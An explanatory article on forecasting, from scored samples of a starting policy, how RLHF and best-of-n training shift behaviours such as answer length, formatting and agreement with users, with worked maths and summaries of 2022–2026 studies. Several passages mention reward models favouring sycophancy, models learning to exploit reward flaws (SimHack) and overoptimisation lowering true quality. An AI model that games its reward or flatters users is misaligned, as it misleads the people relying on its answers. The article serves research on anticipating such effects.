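# How closely reward-weighted forecasts from base-model samples matched behaviour after RLHF and best-of-n training

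## What is forecast, from which samples, and what counts as a match?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce answers that score highly on a reward model, a second network that learns from people's choices between pairs of answers. Reward models often score answers higher for being long, using headings and lists, or agreeing with the user, so training also makes some unwanted behaviours more frequent. Developers usually have to run the training to find out how much a particular reward model will change these behaviours.

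It may be possible to predict how training will change a model's behaviour with less compute than training it. Before training starts, one can sample answers from the model, score them, and check which behaviours go with high scores. *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used about 2,950 GPU-hours for its reported training runs and under 100 for sampling, scoring and fitting reward models. Most direct tests of whether such forecasts match the behaviour of trained models date from 2026.

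### How reward training works

A base model is a language model that has only been pretrained, which means it has learned to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. It assigns a probability to any continuation of any text, but it has not been trained specifically to answer questions. In the next stage, called instruction tuning or supervised fine-tuning, developers continue the next-token training on prompts paired with good answers until the model reliably replies like an assistant.

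Good answers are expensive to write, and qualities such as tone or politeness rarely have one correct example. Comparing two answers is often easier than writing an ideal one, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in their survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Annotators therefore compare answers, and developers fit the reward model so that the difference between two scores gives the probability that a person would choose one answer over the other. Only these differences are meaningful, since adding ten points to the score of every answer to a given prompt would not change the predicted choices. This is why forecasts compare answers to the same prompt.

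Suppose the annotators picked the longer answer a little more often than its content justified. The reward model will then tend to score long answers higher. For example, a model might answer "Why is the sky blue?" with two sentences 70% of the time and a six-paragraph essay 30% of the time. The reward model would score the essay one point higher.

During reinforcement learning, the model repeatedly generates several answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as PPO, RLOO or GRPO adjusts the weights to make higher-scoring answers more probable. PPO limits the size of each update. RLOO compares each answer's score with the average for the other answers to the same prompt, and GRPO also divides by the spread of scores within that group. Without a constraint, the best policy for the sky prompt would be to write the essay every time. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty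 for KL divergence, which measures (in nats) how far the model's distribution over answers has moved from its starting point. The KL coefficient, β, sets the weight of this penalty. With β at 0.5, the exact solution for the sky prompt raises the essay's share from 30% to 76%; a smaller β would raise it further.

Best-of-n uses the same reward model without any training. It draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. With four draws, the chance that at least one is an essay is again 76%, which matches the earlier figure only by coincidence. Best-of-n training then teaches a model to imitate the answers kept this way. A larger n, a smaller β, more training steps and a greater KL divergence all indicate stronger optimisation pressure, but they are not interchangeable.

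### The idea under test

In the sky example, the base model already gives both answers, and training only changes how often it gives each one. If that holds in general, a set of scored samples from the base model is enough to forecast the result of training.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) made this idea precise in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. They pointed out a defect of plain reward maximisation, which is that its best solution is a model that produces only the top-scoring text, even if the reward captures human wishes perfectly. With a KL penalty, the best solution is instead a Bayesian posterior, where the starting model is the prior and the reward provides the evidence. For the sky prompt, the prior gives the essay 30%, the evidence favours it by about 7.4 to 1, and the posterior is 76%. The mathematics is older than the paper. *Agentic Monte Carlo*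 (2026), which reuses the result to simulate reinforcement learning by sampling, traces it to earlier work that treated control as inference.

Korbak and colleagues distinguish between defining a target distribution and approximating it. Reinforcement learning is one way to approximate the target, and filtering samples from the original model is another. If both methods have the same target, the filtered samples can be used to forecast the result of reinforcement learning with less compute. The forecast can be wrong, however, because a training run may fail to reach its target.

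A year later, *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) turned this into a conjecture about real systems, the "RLHF conditioning hypothesis", which holds that RLHF produces something well described as the pretrained model conditioned on some observation, rather than, say, a new kind of agent. This is a broader claim than a forecast of length requires, because it concerns how the model will generalise everywhere, whereas the forecast needs only the average over some set of prompts to move as the reweighting implies. Both have the same weakness, because the Bayesian equivalence holds where training has converged, and practical runs often stop well before that. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models*, an explicit KL penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping at a chosen KL divergence, but this does not show that a run stopped that way has reached the posterior.

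Language models assign some probability, however tiny, to almost every string, so in the strict sense almost no answer is new after training. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) proposes "accessible support" as a more practical notion, meaning the behaviours a model can produce within a finite budget of sampling and search. For a forecast, that budget is the number of answers sampled. Wang and colleagues drew 16 answers to each of 200 prompts from every starting model, or 3,200 per model. A behaviour that occurs once in a thousand answers would turn up about three times in that sample, which is too few to tell whether the reward favours it.

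Researchers disagree about how often training stays within this support. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' account, found that reinforcement learning at its scale mostly sharpened what the base model could already do. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) also finds that starting probability strongly affects what a model learns, but that a sufficiently dense and correct reward can teach behaviours with negligible support at the start. In the artificial world of *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026), the outcome depends on the expected number of groups of attempts that contain a success, which one can estimate before training. Much of this dispute is about hard skills. Forecasts should be more likely to work for length, formatting and agreement with the user, because ordinary samples usually contain plenty of each, in varying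 amounts.

### Three things one might forecast

The most ambitious target is total drift, the full change in a behaviour from the start of a run to the end, such as how much longer answers become. The developer Reflection attempted this in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), starting from an instruction-tuned checkpoint and projecting how reward and various misbehaviours would develop. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, predict only whether agreement with users' false beliefs will rise or fall from its initial level. Total drift is difficult to forecast because it depends on everything about the run, including things that samples and scores do not contain. *SimHack* (2026), which predicts when a model will begin to exploit flaws in its reward, reports that changing the curriculum, learning rate or number of sampled attempts can markedly alter the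 course of training from the same initial model.

A second target is the difference that a change of reward model makes. For example, a developer who adds a length penalty may want to know how much shorter the answers will be than under the old reward after the same number of steps. Because this target is a difference between two runs, much of what they have in common cancels out. Wang and colleagues compared the run under the edited reward with a run under a "placebo", a reward model retrained to reproduce the original scores. Both runs had the same initial weights, random seed and order of prompts. Of the three targets, this is probably the closest to a decision that developers face, since they revise reward models all the time.

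*PoEM* (Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba, 2026) predicts the outcome of training on a new reward by combining models already trained on other rewards, rather than by reweighting samples from the starting model. Because the method uses finished training runs, its success would show that outcomes are predictable, but not that scored samples alone are enough to forecast them.

Finally, one can forecast a ranking, for example of six candidate reward models by how much they will lengthen answers, without predicting the size of each effect. A ranking is also the natural target when forecasting general quality. Researchers then distinguish the proxy reward, which training optimises, from a gold reward, which is a stronger judge's score used as a stand-in for true quality. They standardise both scores and rank the candidates by the gap between them. Most direct tests concern rankings and changes of reward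 model, and there is less evidence on total drift.

### Four grades of match

A forecast can be right in several senses, as an invented example shows. A developer considers three edits to a reward model and computes a raw forecast of the change in length for each, in arbitrary units. The last column shows the changes that the runs then produced.

| Edit | Raw forecast | Scale fitted on these runs (× 42) | Scale fixed beforehand (× 20) | Observed change (tokens) |
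|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | +42 | +20 | +50 |
| B | +2 | +83 | +40 | +90 |
| C | −1 | −42 | −20 | −20 |

The lowest grade of match is getting the direction of change right. All three signs are correct here, which would happen by chance one time in eight. But comparing a forecast with chance can make it look better than it is. If nearly every reward model lengthens answers, someone who always guesses "longer" will also do well. Wang and colleagues scored a direction only where the forecast had the same sign for all their starting models, which leaves out uncertain cases.

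The next level of match is in ranking, which researchers usually report as a Spearman correlation. This is 1 when two orderings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The forecast above ranks the edits correctly (B, A, C), but a random ordering of three items would be correct one time in six. With six items, the chance is one in 720.

The raw forecast gives the proportions between changes but not their size, which depends on β, the learning rate and the number of steps. Researchers often set the size by choosing the scale factor that best fits the observed changes, which is about 42 in the table. The usual measure of success is the explained share, the fraction of the squared observed change that the scaled forecast accounts for. It is 95% here, and a forecast of no change would get zero. Because the factor is fitted to the same runs being tested, a high share shows that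 the proportions were right, but not that researchers could have predicted the figure of 90 tokens in advance. Using more factors makes a good fit easier to get, so it matters whether a test used one for everything or, as in the main analysis of Wang and colleagues, one for each behaviour.

For the highest grade, a forecast must predict size using a scale fixed beforehand, normally at a value from earlier runs. With a factor of 20, the explained share in the example falls but is still 69%, even though the forecast for edit B is less than half of what happened. Only at this grade can a bad scale hurt the result, because a fixed factor can push the explained share below zero, which is impossible when the factor is fitted to the same runs.

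Two training runs with the same recipe can produce models that behave differently, so no forecast should have to be perfect. Hamidieh and colleagues sensibly compare their prediction errors with the difference between two training runs on the same reward.

### Forecasts before and after the fact

A calculation that needs the trained model is not a forecast, however accurate it is. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) track behaviours closely through training with an equation from evolutionary biology, but the equation needs the probability of each answer both before and after an update. They say explicitly that it accounts for changes rather than predicting them. *SimHack* has a workable rule, which lets the forecaster sample from the initial model and learn from other runs, but not see any updates, checkpoints or outputs from the run being forecast.

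Retrospective forecasts technically follow that rule, because they use only information that was available at the start, but someone computes them after the results are known. A researcher who knows the results can, without meaning to, favour a forecast when choosing which steps to average over, which behaviours to include, which units to use and which runs to set aside as failures. In Wang and colleagues' study, for example, the ranking of the two forecasting methods reverses under one way of scoring the runs that was not in their plan. Their main result is better protected because they wrote the plan first, including a rule for setting aside runs in which more than 10% of answers hit the length limit. They changed the design four times afterwards, and they list the changes. They also label one set of forecasts, for 13 earlier modifications of a reward, as retrospective, since they knew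 how those runs had ended. A retrospective forecast is still some evidence, particularly when it has no adjustable parameters, as was the case here, but it is weaker evidence than a forecast made public before the results were known.

### Whose samples?

The idea began with base models. Korbak and colleagues use a pretrained model as the prior, and the conditioning hypothesis is also stated in terms of the pretrained distribution. In practice, according to Liu and colleagues, the KL penalty usually measures divergence from a model that has already been instruction-tuned.

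*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows how differently a base model and a trained model can continue the same text. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base model Llama 3.1 405B supplies the name and then continues with text about Jeb Bush, an executive order, an internet gambling law and a treaty on plant varieties. Tülu 3 405B, which has had instruction tuning and reward training, names George W. Bush, gives his dates in office and stops.

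The choice of which model to sample from could easily change a forecast. Long base-model samples have often drifted off topic, and a reward model may well score them low, while long samples from an instruction-tuned model are more likely to be thorough answers and to score high. The same reward model could therefore appear to penalise length in one set of samples and reward it in the other. Only the instruction-tuned samples are relevant to a training run that starts from the instruction-tuned model.

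I call the model that supplies the samples the starting policy. It may not be a raw base model, even when it is described as "base". Wang and colleagues worked with a model called Qwen3-1.7B-Base, but the starting policies in their main experiment had already gone through instruction tuning, 600 steps of reward training with RLOO and 50 further steps against the placebo. Shapira and colleagues use "base policy" for whatever fixed model the optimisation starts from. Successful forecasts from such starting points support the reweighting idea, but they don't show whether samples from a raw base model would have given the same forecast.

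A model with the right weights can still produce the wrong samples if the prompt is formatted incorrectly. Wang and colleagues at first sampled without the chat template, the markup that separates the user's turn from the model's. Their estimates of how much particular features raised the reward model's score were 2.6 to 3.8 times too high, and they discarded the measurements.

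## How is a forecast computed from scored samples?

Each method below calculates how the average behaviour changes when higher-scoring answers are given more weight. The methods differ in how they set the weights.

In an invented example, a model has three possible answers to a prompt. It gives a 100-token answer with probability 0.5, a 200-token answer with probability 0.4 and a 400-token answer with probability 0.1. The reward model scores them 0, 1 and 2 respectively. Before training, the mean length is 50 + 80 + 40 = 170 tokens.

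### The tilted optimum

Write p(y) for the probability that the starting policy gives answer y, r(y) for the reward, and q(y) for the probability after training. KL-regularised training looks for the q that maximises

average reward under q − β × KL(q, p),

where KL(q, p) is the average of log(q(y)/p(y)) over answers drawn from q. The reward r(y) is the same thing as β × log exp(r(y)/β), so both terms fit inside one logarithm:

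−β × average under q of log[ q(y) / (p(y) exp(r(y)/β)) ].

The products p(y) exp(r(y)/β) do not add up to one. Dividing them by their sum, Z, gives a proper distribution, the tilted optimum:

tilted(y) = p(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

The objective is then β log Z − β × KL(q, tilted). The first term does not depend on q. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best q is the tilted distribution. This assumes that training can produce any distribution over answers, which a real network can only approximate.

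*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which uses this result to train on preferences without a separate reward model, notes that Z takes a lot of computation to estimate because it is a sum over every possible answer. A forecast needs only the average of a behaviour, which can be estimated from samples without computing Z. Samples from the starting policy already appear in proportion to p(y), so the reweighted forecast multiplies each sample's value for the behaviour by exp(r(y)/β), adds up the results and divides by the total weight.

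When 1/β is 0.5, the weights in the example are 1, 1.65 and 2.72. Multiplying them by the starting probabilities gives 0.5, 0.659 and 0.272, which add up to 1.431. Dividing by this sum gives the three answers probabilities of 34.9%, 46.1% and 19.0%, and the mean length is 203 tokens. When 1/β is 4, the longest answer has a weight of 2,981, its probability rises to 93%, and the mean length is 386 tokens.

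### From weights to a covariance

The change in a behaviour can also be written as a covariance. Call the behaviour f and the weight w = exp(r/β). Its mean after tilting is mean(f × w) / mean(w), with both means taken over the starting policy, and mean(w) is Z. Subtracting the original mean of f leaves mean(f × w) − mean(f) × mean(w) on top, which is the definition of a covariance. So, as Shapira and colleagues prove for any bounded behaviour,

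change in f = Cov(f, exp(r/β)) / Z.

In the example with 1/β at 0.5, the covariance is 290.6 − 170 × 1.431 = 47.3. Dividing that by 1.431 gives an increase of 33 tokens, which again takes the mean from 170 to 203.

Shapira and colleagues use β for the quantity written here as 1/β. A large β means strong optimisation in their paper but weak optimisation in most other papers on RLHF.

When r/β is small, exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β and Z is close to one. The constant 1 has no covariance with anything, which leaves the covariance forecast:

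change in f ≈ Cov(f, r) / β.

The mean reward in the example is 0.6 and the mean of length times reward is 160, so the covariance is 160 − 170 × 0.6 = 58. When 1/β is 0.5, the forecast is 170 + 29 = 199 tokens, four fewer than the exact figure. When 1/β is 4, the forecast is 170 + 232 = 402 tokens, which is longer than any answer the model can give.

Shapira and colleagues also prove that, as 1/β increases, the mean of a behaviour changes at a rate equal to its covariance with reward under the current policy. In the example, this covariance starts at 58, rises to 73 at 1/β = 0.5 and falls to 14 at 1/β = 4, because nearly all answers are then the longest one. The linear forecast is wrong because it uses 58 throughout and leaves out the higher-order terms that would correct it.

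For a behaviour that an answer either has or lacks, such as a refusal, the covariance is P × (1 − P) × the gap in mean reward between answers with the behaviour and answers without it, where P is the share of answers that have it. For the sky prompt, with essays at 30%, a reward gap of one point and β at 0.5, the linear forecast is a rise of 0.3 × 0.7 × 1 / 0.5 = 0.42, or 42 percentage points, to 72%. The exact result was 76%. If only 2% of answers had been essays, the same gap would have given a rise of about 4 points. The linear forecast is therefore small for behaviours that are almost absent or almost universal at the start.

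A behaviour can covary with reward even if it does not affect the score itself. If thorough answers score well and also contain more headings, headings will have a positive covariance with reward, and the forecast will be that they become more common. A forecast should usually include this effect, because training raises the probability of whole answers, including the parts that did not raise the score.

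The reweighted forecast is in principle better than the linear one because it involves no approximation, but it can be unusable at the values of β that developers choose. Wang and colleagues trained with β at 0.005. At that setting, an answer that scores 0.1 higher than another gets e²⁰, or about 485 million, times the weight. With 16 sampled answers, the reweighted forecast then amounts to the behaviour of the top-scoring answer, while the covariance uses all 16.

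### What one training step does

The same covariance also describes a single small training step, which is useful because a run may stop long before the tilted optimum. Suppose that an update multiplies each answer's probability by exp(η × advantage) and renormalises, where η is a small step size and the advantage is the reward minus a baseline. This is the tilting formula with η in place of 1/β, so one step changes the behaviour by about η × Cov(f, r). The baseline has no effect because it is the same for every answer to the prompt. After T steps the change is about η × T × Cov(f, r), provided that the covariance has barely changed.

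The resemblance arises because each step of this kind of update solves a small KL-regularised problem, with the penalty measured from the previous step's policy instead of the original one. *Elementary Analysis of Policy Gradient Methods* (Liu, Li and Wei, 2024) describes the update as mirror descent with a KL divergence.

Wang and colleagues cover both cases with one formula. For a change along a single behaviour, the multiplier on the covariance after t steps is (1 − exp(−ηβt)) / β. Early in training this is about ηt and does not depend on β. Later it levels off at 1/β, the value for the tilted optimum.

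The step size η measures movement in log-probabilities, so it differs from the learning rate in a configuration file, which scales changes to the network's weights. Wang and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.000002 for 200 steps, a product of 0.0004. The multipliers that best fitted their three main behaviours were 41, 47 and 49, so neither that product nor the 200 implied by the tilted optimum would have given the right size in advance.

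The simple covariance result also depends on the type of update. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) shows that the natural policy gradient, which corrects each step for how strongly it changes the model's output distribution, multiplies probabilities in this way. An ordinary policy gradient changes each option's logit (its log-probability before normalisation) by η × probability × advantage, according to *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025). The extra probability factor favours options that are already common. In the length example, the 200-token answer has an advantage of 0.4 and the 400-token answer has 1.4. Multiplying by their probabilities gives 0.16 and 0.14, so the ordinary gradient raises the logit of the 200-token answer more, even though that answer has the lower score.

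PPO, RLOO and GRPO match neither case exactly, because they adjust a network whose weights are shared between all answers. There is some evidence that this mismatch matters. Entropy, a measure of how evenly a model spreads its probability, has a one-step formula of the same kind. *No Free Lunch* (2025), a study of training on a model's own confidence, derives it from the covariance between advantage and log-probability. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compared covariance formulas like this with real runs and found generally small rank correlations with the change in entropy at each step. The paper suggests that this is because the formulas assume a simpler optimiser than the one in use. The covariances and the entropy changes also both fluctuated a lot from step to step. A forecast of length or formatting adds up dozens or hundreds of steps,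 over which some of that noise should cancel, so I think this result casts more doubt on forecasts of single steps than on forecasts of whole runs.

### The best-of-n version

Best-of-n has no β, and it takes account of an answer's rank but not of its exact score. Let U(y) be the share of the starting policy's answers to the same prompt that score no higher than y. If y is one of the n draws, it wins when the other n − 1 all score no higher, which has probability U(y)ⁿ⁻¹. Any of the n draws could be the winner, so best-of-n multiplies the starting probability of y by n × U(y)ⁿ⁻¹. The change in a behaviour is then

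change in f = n × Cov(f, Uⁿ⁻¹).

The proof by Shapira and colleagues assumes that no two draws tie for the top score. This is reasonable for answers of several hundred tokens, since a model will rarely write the same one twice. The assumption fails in the three-answer example, where four draws will often include the 200-token answer more than once. The formula then counts the same win several times and gives a mean length of 279 tokens.

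*BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024), which presents a method for training a model to imitate best-of-n, gives a formula that allows for repeated answers. With only three possible answers, direct calculation gives the same result. All four draws are the 100-token answer with probability 0.5⁴ = 6.25%. None of them is the 400-token answer with probability 0.9⁴ = 65.61%, so that answer is chosen the other 34.39% of the time. The 200-token answer is chosen the remaining 59.36% of the time. The mean length is about 263 tokens.

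| | Reward | Start | 1/β = 0.5 | 1/β = 4 | Best-of-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of 100 tokens | 0 | 50% | 34.9% | 0.2% | 6.3% |
| Probability of 200 tokens | 1 | 40% | 46.1% | 6.8% | 59.4% |
| Probability of 400 tokens | 2 | 10% | 19.0% | 93.0% | 34.4% |
| Exact mean length | | 170 | 203 | 386 | 263 |
| Linear forecast | | | 199 | 402 | |

Sessa and colleagues show that best-of-n is itself a tilted optimum, but for a different reward, essentially the logarithm of U, with a KL coefficient of 1/(n − 1). The difference matters when a few answers have extreme scores. If the longest answer in the example scored 10 instead of 2, best-of-4 would still give 263 tokens, because the ranking is unchanged. The tilted optimum with 1/β at 0.5 would rise from 203 tokens to 382.

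The estimate of U is the share of sampled answers that score no higher than the given answer. Sessa and colleagues used 16 samples per prompt for this estimate when training a summarisation model, and found that even a limited number worked well. Errors in U matter more as n grows, because the formula raises U to a higher power.

### Why covariances are taken within each prompt

A forecast covers hundreds of prompts, so the covariance between length and score is computed within each prompt and then averaged. Pooling all the answers first can give the wrong sign. Take two prompts with two equally likely answers each. One asks for a capital city, and its answers have 20 and 40 tokens and score 5 and 6. The other asks for an essay, and its answers have 500 and 700 tokens and score 1 and 2. The longer answer scores higher on both prompts, and the covariances are 5 and 50, which average 27.5.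 The covariance over all four answers pooled together is −542.5, because the essay answers are longer and score lower than the capital-city answers.

The forecast takes a covariance for each prompt and averages the results, because training can only move probability between answers to the same prompt. The tilted optimum has a separate Z for each prompt, and a lemma in *Direct Preference Optimization* shows that changing the reward by an amount that depends only on the prompt leaves this optimum unchanged.

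### Replacing one reward model with another

When the target is the effect of a change of reward model, the forecast is the new covariance minus the old one, times the multiplier. Covariances subtract neatly, so this is the same as

difference in f ≈ multiplier × Cov(f, r_new − r_old).

Suppose the new reward model in the three-answer example subtracts half a point for every 100 tokens. The reward differences are −0.5, −1 and −2, and their covariance with length is −40.5. With 1/β at 0.5, the forecast is that answers will be about 20 tokens shorter than under the old reward. The exact difference is 24 tokens, as the average length falls from 203 to 179. Answers are still longer than the original average of 170 because the new reward model scores both longer answers above the shortest one. To forecast whether the penalty would stop answers from growing at all, a developer would need the covariance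 of length with the new reward alone. This is 17.5, and because it is positive, the forecast is that answers will still grow.

Both sets of scores must be on the scale that training will use. If a new reward model doubles every old score, the new reward minus the old reward equals the old reward. The formula then correctly predicts that, under RLOO, everything the old reward favoured will change more.

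### What GRPO changes

Under GRPO, doubling every score has no effect, because the algorithm divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the scores in its group. The forecast must do the same. Wang and colleagues replace the reward r with r/s, where s is the standard deviation for that prompt. The two reward models usually have different spreads, so each needs its own division before the subtraction:

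difference in f ≈ multiplier × [ Cov(f, r_new/s_new) − Cov(f, r_old/s_old) ].

In the length example, s is 0.66 and the covariance becomes 87 instead of 58. If the rewards were 0, 0.1 and 0.2, the ordinary covariance would drop to 5.8, but the GRPO version would still be 87. A prompt whose answers all score nearly alike can therefore count as much as one whose answers have very different scores.

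*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) works out this effect for rewards that only mark answers right or wrong. With large groups, GRPO weights the same improvement more than twice as heavily on a prompt the model solves 5% or 95% of the time as on one it solves half the time. The variant Dr. GRPO leaves out the division, so the ordinary covariance applies.

Group size matters too, because a standard deviation computed from a few scores depends heavily on which answers were drawn. In a group of two, dividing by the standard deviation leaves only the sign of the difference between the two rewards (*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, 2026). Each answer's expected advantage is then the chance that it scores higher than another randomly drawn answer minus the chance that it scores lower. The first-order change in any behaviour is therefore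 proportional to the change that best-of-2 would produce, which is 43 tokens in the example.

Larger groups have no such simple formula. For a reward that includes a bonus for diverse answers, *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* computed numerically where training would settle, and the trained 9-billion-parameter models ended within 0.01 of the prediction for groups of four and eight. Wang and colleagues used a simpler method, estimating s from 16 samples, but their training used groups of eight, so their GRPO forecast is approximate even for the first step.

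### The published recipe

Wang and colleagues describe a procedure for a developer who is about to replace a reward model. The developer first samples about 16 answers to each of a few hundred prompts from the current policy, using the same decoding settings as in training. In their own experiments, Wang and colleagues used a temperature of 1.0, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, and a limit of 1,024 tokens. The answers averaged about 500 tokens, and fewer than 4% reached the limit.

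Both reward models then score every answer, and the developer standardises the scores with the constants that training will use. For GRPO, the developer also divides the scores by their standard deviation within each prompt. The next step is to measure each behaviour of interest, for example with a token count, a rule that finds headings or a classifier for refusals. The developer computes the covariance between this measure and the reward difference for each prompt, then averages over prompts. Dividing by the behaviour's own standard deviation within prompts allows comparisons between behaviours such as length and headings. If scores from a stronger judge are available, the developer can use the same calculation to forecast whether quality will rise or fall.

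The sign of each covariance gives the forecast direction. A small covariance may have the wrong sign by chance, so a developer can resample the prompts many times and check whether the sign holds. When forecasting quality, Wang and colleagues counted a sign only if the interval from this resampling excluded zero. To forecast the size of a change, a developer needs one multiplier per behaviour, fitted to an earlier change of reward model in the same training setup.

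After training begins, the developer tracks the policy's KL divergence from its starting point, and samples and scores a new set of answers at a checkpoint. If a covariance has changed size or sign by then, the original forecast no longer describes what the reward favours.

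## Does best-of-n sampling show what training will do?

Best-of-n sampling starts from the same scored answers as a forecast and only changes how often each answer appears, so a forecast of best-of-n can be wrong only because the number of samples is limited. Using best-of-n to forecast reinforcement learning is less reliable. It assumes, without a mathematical guarantee, that a network trained for hundreds of steps will favour roughly the same answers as a filter on the original model.

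### Measuring best-of-n from a fixed set of samples

Suppose a developer has 16 scored answers to a prompt and wants to estimate the average length of best-of-4 answers. There are 1,820 ways to pick four answers out of 16. The top-scoring answer wins every group that contains it, or 25% of the groups. The second-best wins 20%, the third-best wins 16%, and the bottom three never win. Averaging the 16 lengths with these weights gives an unbiased estimate of the mean length under best-of-4.

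This calculation doesn't require a learning rate, number of steps or KL coefficient, and unlike the covariance forecast it involves no approximation. But it becomes noisier as n grows. Best-of-16 gives all the weight to one answer per prompt, so 200 prompts provide only 200 useful answers. That is enough to estimate average length, but a behaviour found in 2% of the winning answers would appear only about four times.

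### How far best-of-n moves the model

Best-of-n multiplies the probability of an answer by n × Uⁿ⁻¹, where U is the share of the starting policy's answers that score no higher. Its KL divergence from the starting policy is the average of the logarithm of that factor over the winning answers, or

log n + (n − 1) × average of log U.

If no two answers tie, U is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The largest of n such numbers has an average logarithm of −1/n, which gives

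KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

The distance from the base model is 0.64 nats for n = 4, 1.84 for n = 16 and 5.91 for n = 1,000. It grows with the logarithm of n, so best-of-n quickly becomes impractical for moving the model a long way. Reaching 25 nats would take about 200 billion draws.

The formula is only an upper bound when the model can give the same answer more than once. In the earlier example with answers of 100, 200 and 400 tokens, the true KL of best-of-4 is 0.53 nats, while the formula gives 0.64. As n increases, best-of-n picks the 400-token answer almost every time. The base model gives that answer 10% of the time, so the KL levels off at log 10, or 2.3 nats, while the formula keeps rising. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) derives a tighter estimate that accounts for the probability of individual answers. The correction is negligible for long answers,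 which almost never repeat word for word, but it could matter for one-word answers or refusals with fixed wording.

### Best-of-n and the tilted optimum at equal KL

The tilted optimum has the highest average reward of any policy at the same KL, so best-of-n can at most equal it. The table shows how close it comes when the starting policy's scores follow a normal distribution. The last two columns give the rise in mean score, in standard deviations.

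| n | KL (nats) | Rise with best-of-n | Rise with tilted optimum at the same KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.03 | 1.13 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.77 | 1.92 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 3.24 | 3.44 |

Best-of-n achieves between 91% and 94% of the maximum possible rise, which is shown in the last column and equals the standard deviation times √(2 × KL). *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proves that no policy can exceed this maximum when rewards are normally distributed.

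The match is even closer for win rate, the chance that an answer beats a random answer from the starting policy. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, show that best-of-n wins n/(n + 1) of the time and that the best possible policy at the same KL wins less than one percentage point more often. The gap is widest at n = 2, where best-of-n wins 66.7% of the time and the best possible policy wins 67.6%.

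Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, get closer still to the tilted optimum with "best-of-Poisson", which sets the number of samples to one plus a random draw from a Poisson distribution. At equal average reward, this method and the optimum differed by at most 0.007 nats in KL. By the same measure, plain best-of-2 is about 0.02 nats from the optimum.

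The results on win rate and best-of-Poisson both concern a tilted optimum for percentile ranks, which are spread evenly between 0 and 1. PPO and RLOO use the actual scores, which may be bunched together or include outliers. Two policies with the same KL can also behave differently. In the three-answer example, the tilted optimum at 0.53 nats has a mean length of 277 tokens, compared with 263 for best-of-4.

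*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) studies soft best-of-n, which draws n answers and picks one at random with probability proportional to exp(r/β). This method approaches the tilted optimum as n grows with β fixed, and ordinary best-of-n as β shrinks with n fixed.

The reweighted forecast uses the same weights as soft best-of-n, so a forecast computed from 16 samples per prompt estimates the behaviour of soft best-of-16. At a β of 0.005, which Wang and colleagues used in training, this is practically the same as best-of-16. The forecast therefore describes a policy at most 1.84 nats from the starting policy, even if the true tilted optimum is much farther away.

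*Sample, Don't Search* (2025) gives an approximate conversion between n and β that relies on strong assumptions. If scores have a standard deviation of one point, n = 16 corresponds to a β of about 0.62 and n = 1,000 to about 0.32. A β of 0.005 would correspond to an n with thousands of digits. Best-of-n sampling can therefore imitate the tilted optimum only when β is far larger than the values some developers use. However, a training run with a small β may stop long before it reaches its optimum.

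### Early comparisons with reinforcement learning

Researchers noticed early on that reinforcement learning resembles best-of-n sampling. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) used PPO to train Anthropic models of up to 52 billion parameters, which had already learned to behave as if a prompt had told them to be a good assistant. The KL penalty's coefficient was 0.001, so small that they thought the penalty might be unnecessary.

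For much of training, the reward model's score rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence. An earlier study of summarisation had found similar scaling for rejection sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring answers out of many. Bai and colleagues suggested that reinforcement learning might be changing the model in much the same way as rejection sampling. They also conjectured that, while the score rose in this way, training might be concentrating the model on things it already does rather than teaching it new skills.

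Their own explanation of the straight line makes it weak evidence that training resembles best-of-n sampling. When a policy changes by a small amount, reward rises in proportion to the change and KL in proportion to its square. Almost any smooth path away from the starting policy will therefore begin as a straight line when reward is plotted against the square root of KL, even if it leads to quite different answers from best-of-n. The slope is more informative, because the line is shallower when much of the KL comes from changes unrelated to reward.

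In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) compared best-of-n directly with PPO. The starting policies were instruction-tuned GPT-3 models, mostly with 1.2 billion parameters. A reward model with 6 billion parameters replaced human judges and provided the gold reward. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, most of which were used to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues then optimised against the proxies with each method and measured how the gold reward changed.

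Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they fitted these curves:

- Best-of-n: gold reward = d × (a − b × d)
- Reinforcement learning: gold reward = d × (a − b × log d)

The constants a and b differ between methods and reward models, and b is unrelated to the KL coefficient. Both curves rise to a peak and then fall, but the reinforcement learning curve falls more slowly. It returns to its starting value at about 7.4 times the KL of its peak, compared with four times for best-of-n. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails very close to the start, where its slope would be infinite.

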